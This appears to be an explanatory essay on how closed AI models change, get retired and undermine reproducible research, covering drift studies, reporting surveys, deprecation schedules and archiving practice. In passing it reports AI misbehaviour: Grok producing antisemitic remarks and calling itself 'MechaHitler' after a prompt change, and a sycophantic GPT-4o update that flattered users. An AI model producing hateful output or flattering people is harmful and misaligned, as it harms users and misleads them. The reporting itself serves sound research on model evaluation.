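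Less than two months later, Grok's instructions changed again, this time by accident. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the team as saying that a code update late on July 7 had brought back old instructions about how Grok should treat users' posts. Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler." The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. Musk first said, on July 9, that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. xAI's later, fuller account blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

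People who talk to Grok on X don't choose a model ID, and an ID that fixed only the weights would not have fixed the prompt. Publishing the prompt is a better safeguard, but the July instructions were added through a code update. A published prompt shows outsiders what the model received only if the software sends exactly that text with nothing added.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known study of a changing model, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had openly labeled the snapshots as different versions and offered both through its API. In a result from the paper's first version that made headlines, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and only 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

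The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) soon found a flaw, which they described in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering yes. When they tried 500 composite numbers (those with factors other than 1 and themselves), the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite." The default guess had reversed, but neither version was really checking the numbers.

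They distinguished between a model's capability (what it can do given a suitable prompt) and its behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt). The study had shown a change in behavior but no loss of capability.

Chen and colleagues revised the test that October, using 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1%, about what random guessing would give. Always answering "prime" would score only 50%, so the March version was doing more than repeating one answer, and the drop looks more like a lost skill. But the March score doesn't show that GPT-4 could test whether a number was prime. The composites came from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of these end in an even digit or a 5. Calling those composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors to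 rule out this kind of shortcut.

The two versions differed most clearly in how they responded to an instruction to think step by step. The average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June, because the June version skipped the reasoning and answered only yes or no. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made almost no difference to the June version's.

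The results on programming problems also depended on the scoring. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests without any editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun adding formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. The June version wrote correct code more often, but its formatting would have broken a program that ran its answers directly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the model's remaining capability is little comfort to a user with such a program.

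Other parts of the study got less attention but are better evidence that behavior changed. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them, but 27% of its answers changed. When the researchers ran each version twice to check for chance, the answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so random variation explains only a small part of the change.

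A model's answers can also change much more than its average score. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers were different. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

A customer who had requested the March snapshot by name would have kept it until OpenAI retired it, but ChatGPT users couldn't choose a snapshot. The study is therefore strong evidence that one update can change a model a great deal, but no evidence that OpenAI changed a model secretly or made it worse to save money. Zou told *Scientific American* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

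### Why user complaints are weak evidence

Many people thought the 2023 study confirmed what they already believed about ChatGPT. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, the programmer Simon Willison was skeptical and thought that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. He was more troubled by OpenAI's lack of release notes. In 2026 users made very similar complaints about Claude Code, and this time Willison concluded that they were "grounded in real problems."

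Reports of decline are hard to assess partly because chatbots give some bad answers even when nothing has changed. If one conversation in a thousand goes badly by chance, a service with 100 million conversations a day will have 100,000 bad ones. The people who have them are the most likely to post about it, and once a rumor of decline spreads, others see ordinary mistakes as confirmation. Anthropic said that in both its 2025 and 2026 incidents, it had trouble telling early reports from normal variation in feedback.

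Users who correctly notice a change often misidentify its cause. A common theory in 2023 was that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save computing costs. In the two Claude cases, the causes were bugs, a default setting and a line in a prompt. A user who sees only worse answers can't distinguish any of these from a change to the model's weights. Several faults at once make the cause even harder to identify, because each affects different people at different times. Anthropic's engineers knew about a load-balancing change on August 29, 2025, but did not immediately connect it to that day's jump in complaints about Claude.

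A lack of complaints doesn't show that a change is harmless. Users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before launch seemed to like it, and their approval helped persuade OpenAI to release it.

Complaints are more useful when they come with records. Anthropic said users helped it find the Claude Code faults by posting specific, reproducible examples. InfoQ describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit the causes Anthropic later identified.

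But the tasks in such logs also change from week to week, and harder tasks could produce some of the same signs. A user who had run a fixed set of tasks in February could have rerun it after March 4 and compared the results. Running the set twice in February would also have shown how much the results varied when nothing had changed.

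## What goes wrong for research when the model is not fixed?

Researchers can check a published result about a closed model in three ways. They can repeat the study on the same model to test the original measurement, repeat it on a successor to test whether the finding carries over to newer models, or reanalyze the answers saved from the original study. Reanalysis can expose mistakes in scoring or statistics, but it can't show whether the model would answer the same way again.

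The Association for Computing Machinery calls a result reproducible if another team gets it using the original materials and the same measuring system, and replicable if another team gets it using its own materials. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) adopted these definitions but found that its own reruns fit neither definition, partly because the models might have changed since the original experiments.

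| What happened | Repeat on the same model | Repeat on a successor | Reanalysis of saved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alias moved | Ruled out under that name, but possible if the old snapshot is known and still available | Possible, and can happen by accident | Possible |
| The developer retired the snapshot | Ruled out, unless the developer grants special access | Possible | Possible |
| The serving stack changed | Possible with the same weights, but not the same configuration | Possible, but the stack may cause some of the difference | Possible |

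The alias is the most likely of these to mislead someone, because a researcher who repeats a July study in December with `chat-latest` gets answers from a newer model without seeing an error message.

Researchers can still reanalyze a study after any of the three changes if the model's answers were saved, and doing so can reveal many problems. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audited seven claims and assumptions behind its own table of results. Only one remained strongly supported, and the audit found every failure without new data. By then, the researchers could no longer query ten of the fifteen models they had named. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) plans for losing access to models by treating its saved measurements as the reference for its numbers, and its code as the reference for anyone who wants to repeat the study on new models.

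Some researchers think repeating a study on other models is the most useful check. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that independent teams run the same test on different model families and later versions. A finding that holds across them matters more than one tied to a single snapshot. But a failed repeat is hard to interpret. For example, Pan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages. They didn't specify the snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues used `gpt-4-0613` when they repeated the test. Over 15 runs, they estimated a range of 45.6% to 55.3%. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, but a different snapshot or a mistake in either team's setup could.

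### A study of "ChatGPT, accessed in spring"

Suppose a study puts 200 questions about medicines to a chatbot and finds that 164 of the answers, or 82%, are safe. The authors publish the questions but identify the model only as "ChatGPT, accessed in spring 2026." A second team asks the same questions in December and gets 70%. It cannot recover:

- **The model.** ChatGPT is an app that offers several models, and its default can depend on the user's subscription.
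- **The version.** Even the name GPT-5.5 Instant would have covered two versions that spring, before and after the May 28 update.
- **The instructions.** The app adds its own system prompt, and the authors' account may have had custom instructions too.
- **The context.** ChatGPT may have remembered earlier conversations. The authors may also have asked all 200 questions in one chat, where early answers could influence later ones.
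- **The settings.** The second team doesn't know the reasoning effort, or whether the app switched models partway through.
- **The sampling.** The authors may have asked each question once, or asked it five times and counted the most common answer.

The second team therefore can't tell whether ChatGPT became less safe. The original result may have been wrong, or the two teams may have tested different systems. An exact date would help identify the version but not most of the other items.

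The same gaps cause trouble when researchers combine studies. Leung and colleagues pooled results on language models in mental health care and grouped four of them as "GPT-4." Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, objected that this name covered several snapshots that behaved differently, and that studies reporting only "ChatGPT" couldn't be assigned to any model. The pooled figure therefore didn't describe any system a clinician could use. Publication dates can rule out some versions, since a paper published in September 2023 can't have used a snapshot released that November.

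In *Authors’ Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agreed that version changes matter. They had recorded versions and test dates where the original studies gave them, and had not guessed the rest. They described the pooled figure as an average across closely related models, and pointed out that health studies rarely test exactly the same intervention. But someone reviewing drug trials can usually look up the dose, while the missing versions and test dates may not be recorded anywhere.

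### How often papers identify the model

Vague descriptions like the one in the invented study are common. Three surveys counted what authors reported:

| | Radiology | Health advice from chatbots | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 246 | 137 | 85 |
| Exact version | 27.6% | – | 8 of 18 checked |
| Date of use | 35.8% | 39.4% | – |
| Temperature or similar settings | 16.7% | – | 34% |
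| Prompts | 41.1% in full | 67.9% in full | 59%, in full or as templates |
| Full answers from the model | – | 47.4% | – |

The radiology figures come from Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, who reviewed papers published between November 2022 and December 2024. Every paper named its model, but most named it too loosely to identify a version. Few reported temperature or similar settings, though the review gives the share as 16.7% in one place and 13.8% in another.

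*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* found that 59 articles on ChatGPT gave a model number, but only as "3.5" or "4." More than half of the studies didn't publish the chatbot's full answers, so outsiders can't reanalyze them without the researchers' help.

Angermeir and colleagues examined 78 software papers from one leading 2024 conference and seven from another. Eight of the 85 didn't name a model and used terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT." The researchers also checked the 18 papers that used OpenAI models and seemed to provide complete code and data, and found that ten didn't specify an exact version.

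They then tried to rerun the 18 studies. Only five could be run, and of those, two partly reproduced the original results and none did so fully. Missing scripts, unrecorded software versions and errors in the published code made up most of the obstacles, and these were unrelated to closed models. Retired models affected five of the 18 studies and were the only obstacle specific to commercial models. The team had also hoped to test OpenAI's promise that pinned models stay stable, but too few authors had pinned one.

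These surveys may be out of date, because the radiology and software papers appeared in 2024 or earlier. Suh and colleagues compared papers from before and after July 25, 2024, when a medical reporting guideline called TRIPOD-LLM came out. The share giving an exact version rose only from 26.6% to 28.7%, and the share publishing full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. Reporting was therefore poor throughout 2024. But the comparison is weak evidence about whether guidelines work, because the later group covers only about five months and many of those authors had probably finished their experiments before the guideline appeared.

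### The Codex shutdown

In March 2023, researchers had an early warning of how quickly a closed model can be withdrawn. OpenAI announced on a Monday that it would end support for Codex by Thursday. Codex was then a model for writing code, not the programming assistant that now has the same name.

AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reported that 96 computer science preprints written since August 2021 had "Codex" in their abstracts. The count left out papers published elsewhere and work in progress, but it may have included papers that mentioned Codex without depending on it. The article's claim that hundreds of papers would become irreproducible is therefore an estimate.

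OpenAI told Codex users to switch to GPT-3.5, which was worse at some tasks. As AI Snake Oil argued, a researcher who tried to reproduce a Codex paper with the newer model and got a different result couldn't tell whether the cause was the change of model or a flaw in the paper.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company hadn't realized how much people liked the model and promised that "we will continue to support it for researchers," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. Researchers had to apply for access, and OpenAI decided who qualified. It offered access only "for a limited period of time" and didn't say how long.

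This later affected one of the 18 papers in Angermeir and colleagues' replication study. The paper proposed a way to improve prompts for summarizing code, and most of its experiments used `code-davinci-002`, a Codex model. Nobody could repeat the tests that measured how much each part of the method helped. The replicators could run only a smaller comparison on GPT-3.5, possibly a newer version than the one used in the original paper. The method still helped slightly with Java, but it now did worse than the simpler alternative with Python and PHP, which reversed the practical recommendation for those two languages. The tests that could not be repeated might have explained why.

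### Comparisons over time

Changes to older models can also make a new one look better or worse, because OpenAI's safety reports compare new models with the latest versions of older ones. In OpenAI's test of long simulated conversations about self-harm, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol stayed within the rules in 90.1% of its answers. That was 6.2 percentage points higher than the original GPT-5.5 Instant and 6.6 points lower than its June update, which Sol replaced. OpenAI published both older scores, but if it had published only one under the name "GPT-5.5 Instant", readers would have seen either an improvement or a decline, depending on which version it used.

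Using the latest version makes sense if the question is whether users will be safer after the switch, but it is a poor guide to progress since launch. Collecting launch scores from successive reports doesn't solve this, because OpenAI's graders, datasets and policies also change over time. In its July report on GPT-5.6, the company merged the hate and harassment categories and warned that readers generally shouldn't compare its results with scores outside the same table.

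OpenAI has had the same difficulty with its own forecasts. It estimates how often a new model will break the rules by having the model answer messages from past conversations. By July, OpenAI had changed this method so much that it couldn't fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release.

The cleanest way to compare models is to run them all on the same test at the same time, which requires the old models to be available. Once a developer retires a model, outsiders have to rely on the model's published scores or saved answers.

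### What guidelines ask authors to record

Current guidelines agree that researchers should report the exact model version, the date, the settings and the prompts. They differ more on what to do when a company doesn't disclose enough.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) requires researchers to report the model's name and version, every setting they configured that affects the output, and the date of the study. They must also publish their prompts, with exceptions for confidential material. Its sample statement gives the GPT-4 version `0125-Preview` on Microsoft's Azure, a temperature of 0.7, a seed of 23487, the date January 10, 2025, and OpenAI's system fingerprint. The fingerprint can help researchers detect a change, but they can't use it to request the old setup.

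TRIPOD-LLM, the medical guideline, has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, according to *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025). One item covers the model's name, version and snapshot date. Medical researchers can also use MI-CLEAR-LLM, a list of minimum reporting items for studies of accuracy, and radiologists got their own checklist, FLAIR, in 2026. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* gives more specific advice for commercial models that keep changing. It recommends that researchers give the full range of dates on which they used the model, report any changes the company announced during that time, keep the inputs and outputs where possible, and say so if the company doesn't guarantee a stable version.

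In July 2026, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist for the behavioral and social sciences, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They ask researchers to report the exact model version or ID, the access date and the settings, as well as whether they used an app or an API and whether the model had any memory of earlier sessions. In the final round, 80 experts voted on the items, and each item needed more than two-thirds support.

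Conversation transcripts didn't reach that threshold, so they are optional. That seems a mistake for studies of closed models, because the saved answers may be all that anyone can examine after a model is gone. Privacy can be a good reason not to publish transcripts, but most studies using standard test questions don't have that problem.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) shows what a completed checklist looks like. It lists model IDs, access dates, settings and the number of repeated runs, and warns that the API aliases may change. Readers can identify what was used much more precisely than in the invented ChatGPT study, but they still can't run a snapshot that has been retired, however well it is described.

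### Should closed models serve as baselines?

Researchers compare a new method or model with an existing system, called a baseline. If the baseline is closed, it may be impossible to repeat the comparison in a few years. ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system for major computational linguistics conferences, tells reviewers not to ask authors for closed baselines. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating a model, comparing it with others or explaining its behavior.

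Besides objecting to changing versions, they argue that a score for a closed system can't be credited to its language model, because hidden prompts, filters or web searches may have contributed. Text alone also often leaves out what a researcher needs to measure. For example, one test describes a camper who forgot her pillow and stuffed an old sweater with something instead. Researchers want to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water," even if its first choice would be neither. They can't measure this directly through an endpoint that returns only text. Asking the model which word makes more sense is a different test, which may favor models trained to answer questions.

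There are still good reasons to include closed models in research. Leaving them out can make a new method look more impressive than it is, because the method may beat every open model and still be worse than a product readers already use. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models as an upper baseline, "however unstable," and as evidence that some system can do a task at all. They also accept using closed models to produce solutions that others can verify; a correct mathematical proof, for example, stays correct after the model that wrote it is no longer available.

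Open weights also solve less than their supporters sometimes suggest. Most of the failures that Angermeir and colleagues found would have happened with open models too, although the European Open Source AI Index concludes from the Codex shutdown that reproducible research requires strictly open-source models. The ten unavailable models in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* included `gemma3:12b`, an open-weight model that its host had retired a month earlier, so Michaelov and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that hosted open-weight models resolve the versioning problem. The real advantage of open weights is that somebody who has the files can run the model elsewhere.

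The two sides also disagree about how strict reviewers should be. Baltes and colleagues would usually treat a missing version or setting as a minor correction and rarely as a reason to reject a paper. Michaelov and colleagues would let reviewers reject a paper that draws conclusions from a closed model without dealing with these problems. The milder rule seems right for a missing date that the authors can still supply, but the stricter one makes more sense when the main claim depends on a model that nobody can identify.

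Baltes and colleagues recommend including an open model alongside any closed one, and this is probably the best default. If the closed model disappears, others can still repeat the open model's half of the comparison. About half of the 85 software papers had no open model. But an open model can't replace the closed one when a study is about the closed product itself, such as whether ChatGPT gives teenagers safe advice.

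## How long does a version stay available, and what is kept afterwards?

A researcher can repeat a study on the same closed model only until the developer withdraws it. Withdrawal usually takes two steps. The developer first deprecates the version, announcing a retirement date and a recommended replacement while the version keeps working. It then retires the version, which OpenAI calls shutdown, and requests return an error. Most of the recent snapshots have gone through both steps within two years of release.

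### Notice periods

| Provider | Notice for general models | Shorter notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months | Three months for specialized variants and image models, as little as two weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | – |
| Google | A published date for each stable model, sometimes only an earliest one | Two weeks for previews |
| Microsoft Azure | At least 60 days, for a date set at launch | 30 days for previews |
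| Amazon Bedrock | Six months for most models | 45 days for some models launched since September 7, 2026 |

OpenAI counts chat, coding and deep research versions as specialized variants. It can retire versions sooner when safety or compliance requires it. It also changes the policy. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave the three-month period only to specialized variants. By November, OpenAI had added image models to that group, and on November 10 it gave `gpt-image-2` three months, whereas the older `gpt-image-1.5` had received six in June.

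In practice, Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. Its *Model deprecations* shows that Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 each got about six months' notice in 2025, but every retirement announced since December 2025 has had 60 to 62 days. Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, which appears to be one year after release for recent models. That date is often more useful than the notice period for planning a study.

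Microsoft sets a model's retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead, and closes the model to new customers after 12 months. It grants no extensions. When the model behind a customer's Azure deployment retires, Azure can automatically move the deployment to a newer model. On March 31, 2026, standard deployments of `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` switched to GPT-5.1. A monthly test that ran through that date would have compared two different models under one deployment name. The `NoAutoUpgrade` setting is better for researchers because it makes the deployment stop working instead of switching models.

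Google and OpenAI have both postponed retirement dates. Google first set the retirement of `gemini-2.5-pro` on its cloud platform for June 17, 2026, a year after release. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer worried that the newer Gemini models were all still previews. Google later changed the date to "Not before October 16, 2026." An older copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists March 24, 2026, as the shutdown date for `gpt-4o-realtime-preview`, but the model stayed available until May 7.

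All these periods apply to APIs, and people who use a model through an app may get much less time. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 15 days later. Altman had promised users ample notice, according to Nairametrics (2026). OpenAI said 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Business and education customers could keep using it until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, according to OpenAI. After the February removal, most people could no longer repeat a study of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, although the API still offered GPT-4o snapshots.

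### Why did GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 get only three months?

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, including the mini versions, on January 14, 2027. This three months' notice is half what OpenAI promises for generally available models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) noted that the notice was shorter than promised and that OpenAI's entry gives no reason. The OpenAI changelog doesn't mention the announcement.

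The snapshots don't seem to qualify for a shorter period, because they aren't previews and don't resemble the specialized variants that OpenAI gives as examples. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have warned customers earlier. Its April 2026 list included the first GPT-4o snapshot and GPT-4.1 nano but none of these snapshots, and when it removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT, it said nothing was changing in the API. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI would remove GPT-4o from the API in February 2026, but OpenAI removed only the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` then.

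OpenAI may have used its exception for safety or compliance without saying so. That is conceivable for GPT-4o, given the sycophantic update of April 2025, but it wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1 is on the same schedule. The date could also be a mistake. OpenAI had to correct its April email, which wrongly listed an unrelated model, `text-embedding-3-small`. But on December 4, seven weeks after the notice, Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) still gave January dates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

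OpenAI hadn't abandoned the six-month rule either, since it gave GPT-5.1 exactly six months' notice on October 1. Most likely, OpenAI broke its own minimum, for reasons it hasn't published. In a thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum, a user complains that the shutdown came "without required notice." It is safer for researchers to treat notice periods as a company's usual practice than as a guarantee.

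### Different dates on different platforms

A snapshot can survive on another company's cloud after its developer retires it, or disappear there first:

| Snapshot | Developer's own API | Another platform |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` | August 5, 2026 | Bedrock: January 8, 2027 |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | November 30, 2026 | Bedrock: April 8, 2027 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | January 14, 2027 | Azure standard deployments: March 31, 2026 |
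| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | January 14, 2027 | Azure: October 14, 2026; Azure Government: October 14, 2027 |

The Bedrock dates come from AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched there before September 7, 2026. A team that lost access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November could keep using it on Bedrock for another four months, but only if it already used the model there. AWS closes a model to new customers once it schedules the model's retirement, and existing customers may lose access if they make no requests for 15 days. A research group that runs its tests once a quarter could therefore be locked out long before the final date. A small automatic request every week would prevent this.

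The developer can also raise a version's price on Bedrock during its last months there. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* gives the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. That may be expensive for a business with heavy traffic, but a study using two million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost only $42.

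AWS promises six months' notice for these models, but on October 10, 2026, it scheduled Claude 3.5 Sonnet for removal from Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore on November 13, 34 days later. Under the newer policy in AWS's *Model lifecycle*, each model's documentation gives its notice period, and GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms.

One of the two Azure dates for GPT-4.1 comes from Microsoft's mid-2026 schedule for ordinary customers, and the other comes from its schedule for government customers. Even a single platform can give conflicting dates. Lu (2026), in *Clarification on OAI Model Expiration Date*, asked which date was official for `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, because Azure's documentation gave April 15, 2026, and the deployment management page gave a different date.

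### Lifespans and the pace of publishing

The next table gives the lifespans of nine snapshots on their developers' own APIs, including scheduled retirements. If a model ID contains a date, the table uses it as the start date, which can be a week or two before the public release. The end date for Gemini comes from *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, an entry in an independent model tracker.

| Snapshot | Released | Notice | Retired | Lifespan |
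|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4-0613` | June 13, 2023 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 40 months |
| `claude-3-opus-20240229` | February 29, 2024 | June 30, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 22 months |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | August 6, 2024 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| `claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219` | February 19, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 months |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | April 14, 2025 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |
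| `claude-opus-4-20250514` | May 14, 2025 | April 14, 2026 | June 15, 2026 | 13 months |
| `gemini-2.5-pro` | June 17, 2025 | – | December 1, 2026 | 17 months |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | August 7, 2025 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | September 29, 2025 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |

The table can't show whether lifespans are shrinking, because any recent model that already has a retirement date must have had a short life, and the longer-lived ones aren't in the table yet. Short lives also aren't new. OpenAI released snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that were both dated June 13, 2023, and the GPT-3.5 snapshot lasted 15 months while the GPT-4 snapshot lasted 40. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) confirms that OpenAI shut down older versions of GPT-4 on October 23 as planned.

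Academic publishing is slow by comparison. Suppose a team starts work on the day a model comes out, spends four months on experiments and two on writing, and then waits nine months for a journal to review and publish the paper. The paper appears 15 months after release. By then, all three of the 2025 Claude Sonnet and Opus models in the table would be unavailable, and GPT-5 would have a month left. If the team chose a conference that took four months instead of nine, the Claude models would have two to four months left when the paper appeared. A year after the journal published the study, a reader could repeat it only with the GPT-4 or GPT-4o snapshot.

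Few teams start on release day, so they usually have less time before the model is retired. A model can also be retired during peer review. If reviewers take three months and then ask for another experiment, Anthropic could have announced and completed a retirement in that time. Authors who expect such requests should collect extra answers from the model before they submit.

### Why developers retire models

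OpenAI said in an April 2026 email, copied in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, that the shutdowns would "improve reliability and simplify model selection." One customer replied that taking away models people had depended on for years did the opposite. Other customers had spent a long time fine-tuning models (training them further on their own examples) and would lose those versions too.

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to how many the company serves.

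Keeping a model available costs much more than storing it, because the model has to be loaded into the memory of specialized chips before it can answer. A model with a trillion weights that each take up one byte needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, whether it gets a million requests a day or ten. If each chip costs $2 an hour, one running copy costs about $19,000 a month. Storing the same weights on disk might cost $20 a month. A running model also needs engineers to keep it working as the software and hardware around it change.

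This is a good argument against keeping every old model running all the time, but a much weaker one against running them occasionally. A developer could bring back a retired model for one week a year and let researchers book time on it. On the same assumptions, the chips for that week would cost about $4,400. Setup would take extra work, but the cost would be small for a company that serves millions of customers.

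### What developers keep

Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving weights long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again. Preservation is valuable because nobody can recover deleted weights, but it does not yet give researchers a model they can test.

Preserved weights are only part of a working model. To run them, someone needs the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), serving code and suitable chips. To reproduce the old behavior closely, they also need the original sampling logic and any hidden system prompt. Neither Anthropic's deprecation documentation nor its Opus 3 announcement mentions keeping the old serving software.

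Claude Opus 3 is the main case of a retired closed model that outsiders can still use. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it in the Claude app for all paying users and offers API access on request, which it says it will grant liberally. The API is better for research because it avoids the app's system prompt, but needing Anthropic's permission is awkward for researchers whose results might embarrass the company. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because users and researchers were unusually attached to it, and it hasn't promised the same for other models.

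OpenAI says developers may "in some cases" be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and directs them to its sales team. It must therefore keep at least some retired models in working order, though its deprecation policy doesn't promise to preserve weights. Dedicated capacity means reserving machines for one customer, which few academics could afford for long. OpenAI offered researchers temporary access after the Codex shutdown, but it did so in response to protests and not as part of a general program.

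Sometimes a model keeps running where most researchers can't use it. If the current schedules hold, American government customers on Azure will be able to use GPT-4.1 for nine months after OpenAI's API stops serving it. Azure also plans to run customers' fine-tuned versions of `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` until October 2027, but these can't replace the original in a study because fine-tuning changes the weights.

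A developer could solve most of these problems by publishing the old weights, which anyone with enough hardware could then run. xAI did this with Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Grok 4 was its current model. OpenAI's customers have asked it to do the same, including in a forum thread that urged it to release the weights of its video model Sora 2 before shutting it down. Users would still need evidence that the published files were the ones the developer had used to serve requests. A hash published while the model was in service would help provide it.

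Developers have reasons not to release the weights of a retired model. Competitors could study the model, and users could remove its safeguards without the developer being able to restore them. These objections are stronger for a one-year-old model than for a five-year-old model that is far less capable than those anyone can already download.

### What evaluators can archive themselves

An evaluator can't save a closed model but can save a detailed record of how it behaved, and doing so takes no permission from the developer beyond ordinary access. A good archive contains:

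- the full text of each request, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and any earlier conversation
- the full response, including the `model` field, refusals, errors and any logprobs
- all settings, including the defaults in force at the time
- the time of each request, the platform and region, and the version of the API
- the code that scored the answers

Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, so requests to that version that set a temperature now return an error. Claude Opus 4.6 is still available, but repeating an old test of it at temperature zero requires an earlier API version.

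Such archives are usually small. Stanford (2024) keeps one for a short safety test of `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613` from HELM, its project for evaluating language models. The files, which include the requests, answers, scores and run settings, total less than two megabytes. Most date from September 10, 2024, three days before OpenAI shut the model down. The largest file Stanford (2024) keeps from a much larger safety benchmark on the same snapshot is 173 megabytes, still small enough for an ordinary laptop.

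In October 2026, two years after the shutdown, a user of OpenAI's forum asked whether anyone had saved answers from that same GPT-3.5 snapshot. HELM's files can supply some, but only for the questions its researchers asked. An archive of benchmark answers can show how the model scored, but not how it would have responded to other questions.

Evaluators should also collect reference samples, which are repeated answers to a fixed set of prompts, so that they can later test whether an endpoint still behaves the same way. Each prompt needs more than one answer. Collecting 50 answers to each of 100 prompts would give 5,000 answers. At 200 tokens per answer, that is a million output tokens, which would cost about $10 at OpenAI's price for GPT-6.1 Sol. Collecting half of the answers a week after the other half would also show how much they vary in normal use. Evaluators should ideally collect the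 samples soon after release, because samples taken after a retirement notice can't reveal an earlier change.

Evaluators should keep the archive somewhere they control. OpenAI's own Evals platform, where customers could build and run tests, became read-only on October 31, 2026. It was due to shut down a month later, and its stored prompts were due to be removed the same day. A team that left its test records there could have lost them while the model it tested was still running.

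A script can check for retirement dates every day, because OpenAI's list of available models now has an optional `shutdown_date` field. Microsoft offers something similar, but its API uses "Deprecated" for a model that no longer works, while its documentation uses the same word for one that still does. A script that reads only the status could misjudge whether a model still works, so it should also check the date.

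### Why documentation needs dated copies

Developers rewrite their documentation, including the parts that look like a historical record. The August 13, 2025 entry in Anthropic's deprecation history covers the announcement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be retired. It now lists `claude-sonnet-5-5` as the recommended replacement, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2026. The entry for September 2024 likewise lists a model from October 2025. The updated entries help customers who still need to switch, but they no longer show what Anthropic recommended at the time.

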